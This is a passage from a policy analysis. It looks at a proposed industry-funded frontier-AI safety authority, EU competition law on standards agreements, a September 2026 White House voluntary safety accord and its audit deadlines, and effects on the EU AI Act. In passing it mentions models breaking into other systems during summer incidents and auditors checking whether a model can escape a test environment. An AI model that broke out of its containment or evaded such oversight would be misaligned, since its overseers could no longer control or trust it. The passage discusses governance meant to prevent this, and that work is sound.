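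Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Those conditions address most of the objections. The four premises support using the companies' money and knowledge in a supervised body much more strongly than they support an unsupervised one.

### Cohere's accusation and EU competition law

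Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

Cohere competes with these laboratories, so it has its own interest in the matter. Its models might also be too weak to count as frontier models, and so be exempt from the rules. But an exemption could also hurt Cohere. Axios reports that Hassabis expects frontier status to carry prestige, and a bank choosing between two suppliers might prefer the one with the authority's certificate, even if the other's model was too limited to need testing.

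Standards agreements between competitors can be perfectly legal. The EU's competition rules apply to them if they affect the European market, even if the companies are American. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, such an agreement normally does not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- Participation is unrestricted, so all competitors in the affected market can help choose the standard.
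- The procedure is transparent, so others can follow planned and current work in good time.
- Nobody has a duty to comply with the standard.
- Everyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The plan would probably not meet the guidelines' condition on participation if it started as reported. Three companies are designing the authority, while Cohere and Europe's Mistral are apparently not involved. Under the guidelines, consulting excluded firms and keeping them informed can reduce the harm. Hassabis also proposed board seats for representatives of open-source developers, and the AI Alliance would be an obvious source of candidates.

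Outsiders know about the authority's design mainly from anonymous sources. That is understandable for a body that does not exist yet, but to be transparent it would have to publish its work programme and drafts once it opened.

A voluntary standard meets the third condition, but critics such as Bengio consider voluntary standards too weak. If the authority obliged its members to comply, it would be more like FINRA and would lose the protection of the guidelines. It would be riskier still if members pressed cloud companies or insurers to refuse uncertified models, because the guidelines treat pressure on third parties to exclude non-compliant products as a serious restriction.

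Access should be easier to arrange. The authority could publish its requirements for free. It could keep its test questions secret and still meet this condition, as long as competitors could have their models tested at the same price and with the same waiting time as founders. Its staff would also have to keep release dates confidential, since a developer that submits a model 30 days before release reveals when it plans to launch.

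Failing a condition does not make an agreement illegal. The Commission would then examine the agreement's actual effects, and the companies could argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. They would have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, that each restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains.

A coordinated slowdown would be the hardest measure to defend. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly mentions agreements that "limit or control" technical development, and a joint pause in training fits those words closely. The companies could argue that a pause prevents a catastrophe, and their argument would be strong if they had evidence of a specific danger. But Gomez's word "cartel" would fit a slowdown that only the participants had approved much better than it would fit a shared test. A slowdown ordered by a government would be legally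 safer.

### The White House accord of September 2026

While the three companies worked on the authority, the US government adopted a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Duball gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

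The text has fewer than 400 words and four main points. Each company should have "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats. The responsible staff should have enough authority to prevent models from breaking into other systems, a clear response to the summer's incidents. An independent external auditor should assess whether the controls work, and a board committee should review the auditor's reports.

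Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. It does allow the four steps to be made law later. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. For example, the Forum's members already test their models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Auditing the controls every year would go further than most of the companies have gone, but the accord apparently does not require it.

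It originally had no deadlines either. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should have | Due by |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
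| An announced plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The "minimum internal standards" are each company's own rules for its own controls, so there may be six different sets and no common standard. One company could, for instance, require two managers to approve any test of a model that has internet access. A competitor with a weaker rule could pass its own audit just as easily.

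The companies also have no deadline for completing the first audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from an accreditation requirement, but the question is fair. An accountant who checks a company's books must follow professional rules and can lose a licence. Nobody has set comparable rules for a firm that checks whether a model can escape from a test environment.

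The planned authority could set such rules, since certifying auditors is one of its reported functions. It could also combine the six sets of internal standards into one. But the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the authority may not exist by then. If it does not, it would later have to either certify auditors its founders had already chosen or embarrass its founders by rejecting them.

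### Status and influence in Europe

The authority is not on the EU's list of recognised bodies, so following its rules would give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Following a company's internal standards would not give one either. Even an American law making the tests compulsory would not change this, although the authority could try to bring its texts into the European system through a recognised body.

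The authority's tests could still help a company comply with Article 55 of the Act, which calls for standardised protocols that hardly exist yet. If all the leading developers used the authority's test for cyberattacks, a company could reasonably tell the AI Office that the test was the best standardised protocol available. If the Office disagreed, it would need to explain what it considered better.

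Certified auditors could have a similar effect. A certificate from the authority would be a convenient way to show that an evaluator is "adequately qualified", as the Code of Practice requires, especially in the first years, when nobody else offers one. The AI Office would have to check whether the certificate showed that an evaluator was independent of the companies that fund the authority.

Companies also prefer to avoid duplicate work, so a developer that has spent 30 days preparing a model for American tests will probably reuse the results in its report to the AI Office. If the tests became a condition for selling in the United States, Mistral and other foreign developers with American customers would need to pass them too. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries rely heavily on decisions by the American regulator. By the time the Commission requests a European standard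 for frontier models, the authority's methods might already be the ones most engineers on the committee know.

This influence has limits. Hassabis briefed European officials on the proposal before publishing it, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects Brussels and other allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. The accord also concentrates on misuse and on models that break into other systems, whereas the Code requires companies to consider large-scale manipulation and look for risks to fundamental rights as well. A model could therefore pass every American test without anyone having checked it for these additional risks.

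The AI Office could benefit from the American arrangements without recognising them. From 2027 the six companies should have internal standards in writing and, eventually, auditors' reports. The Office could probably ask for these documents where they concern a model sold in Europe. It could then use an auditor's report commissioned to satisfy a voluntary American accord to find where a company had fallen short of its European duties.
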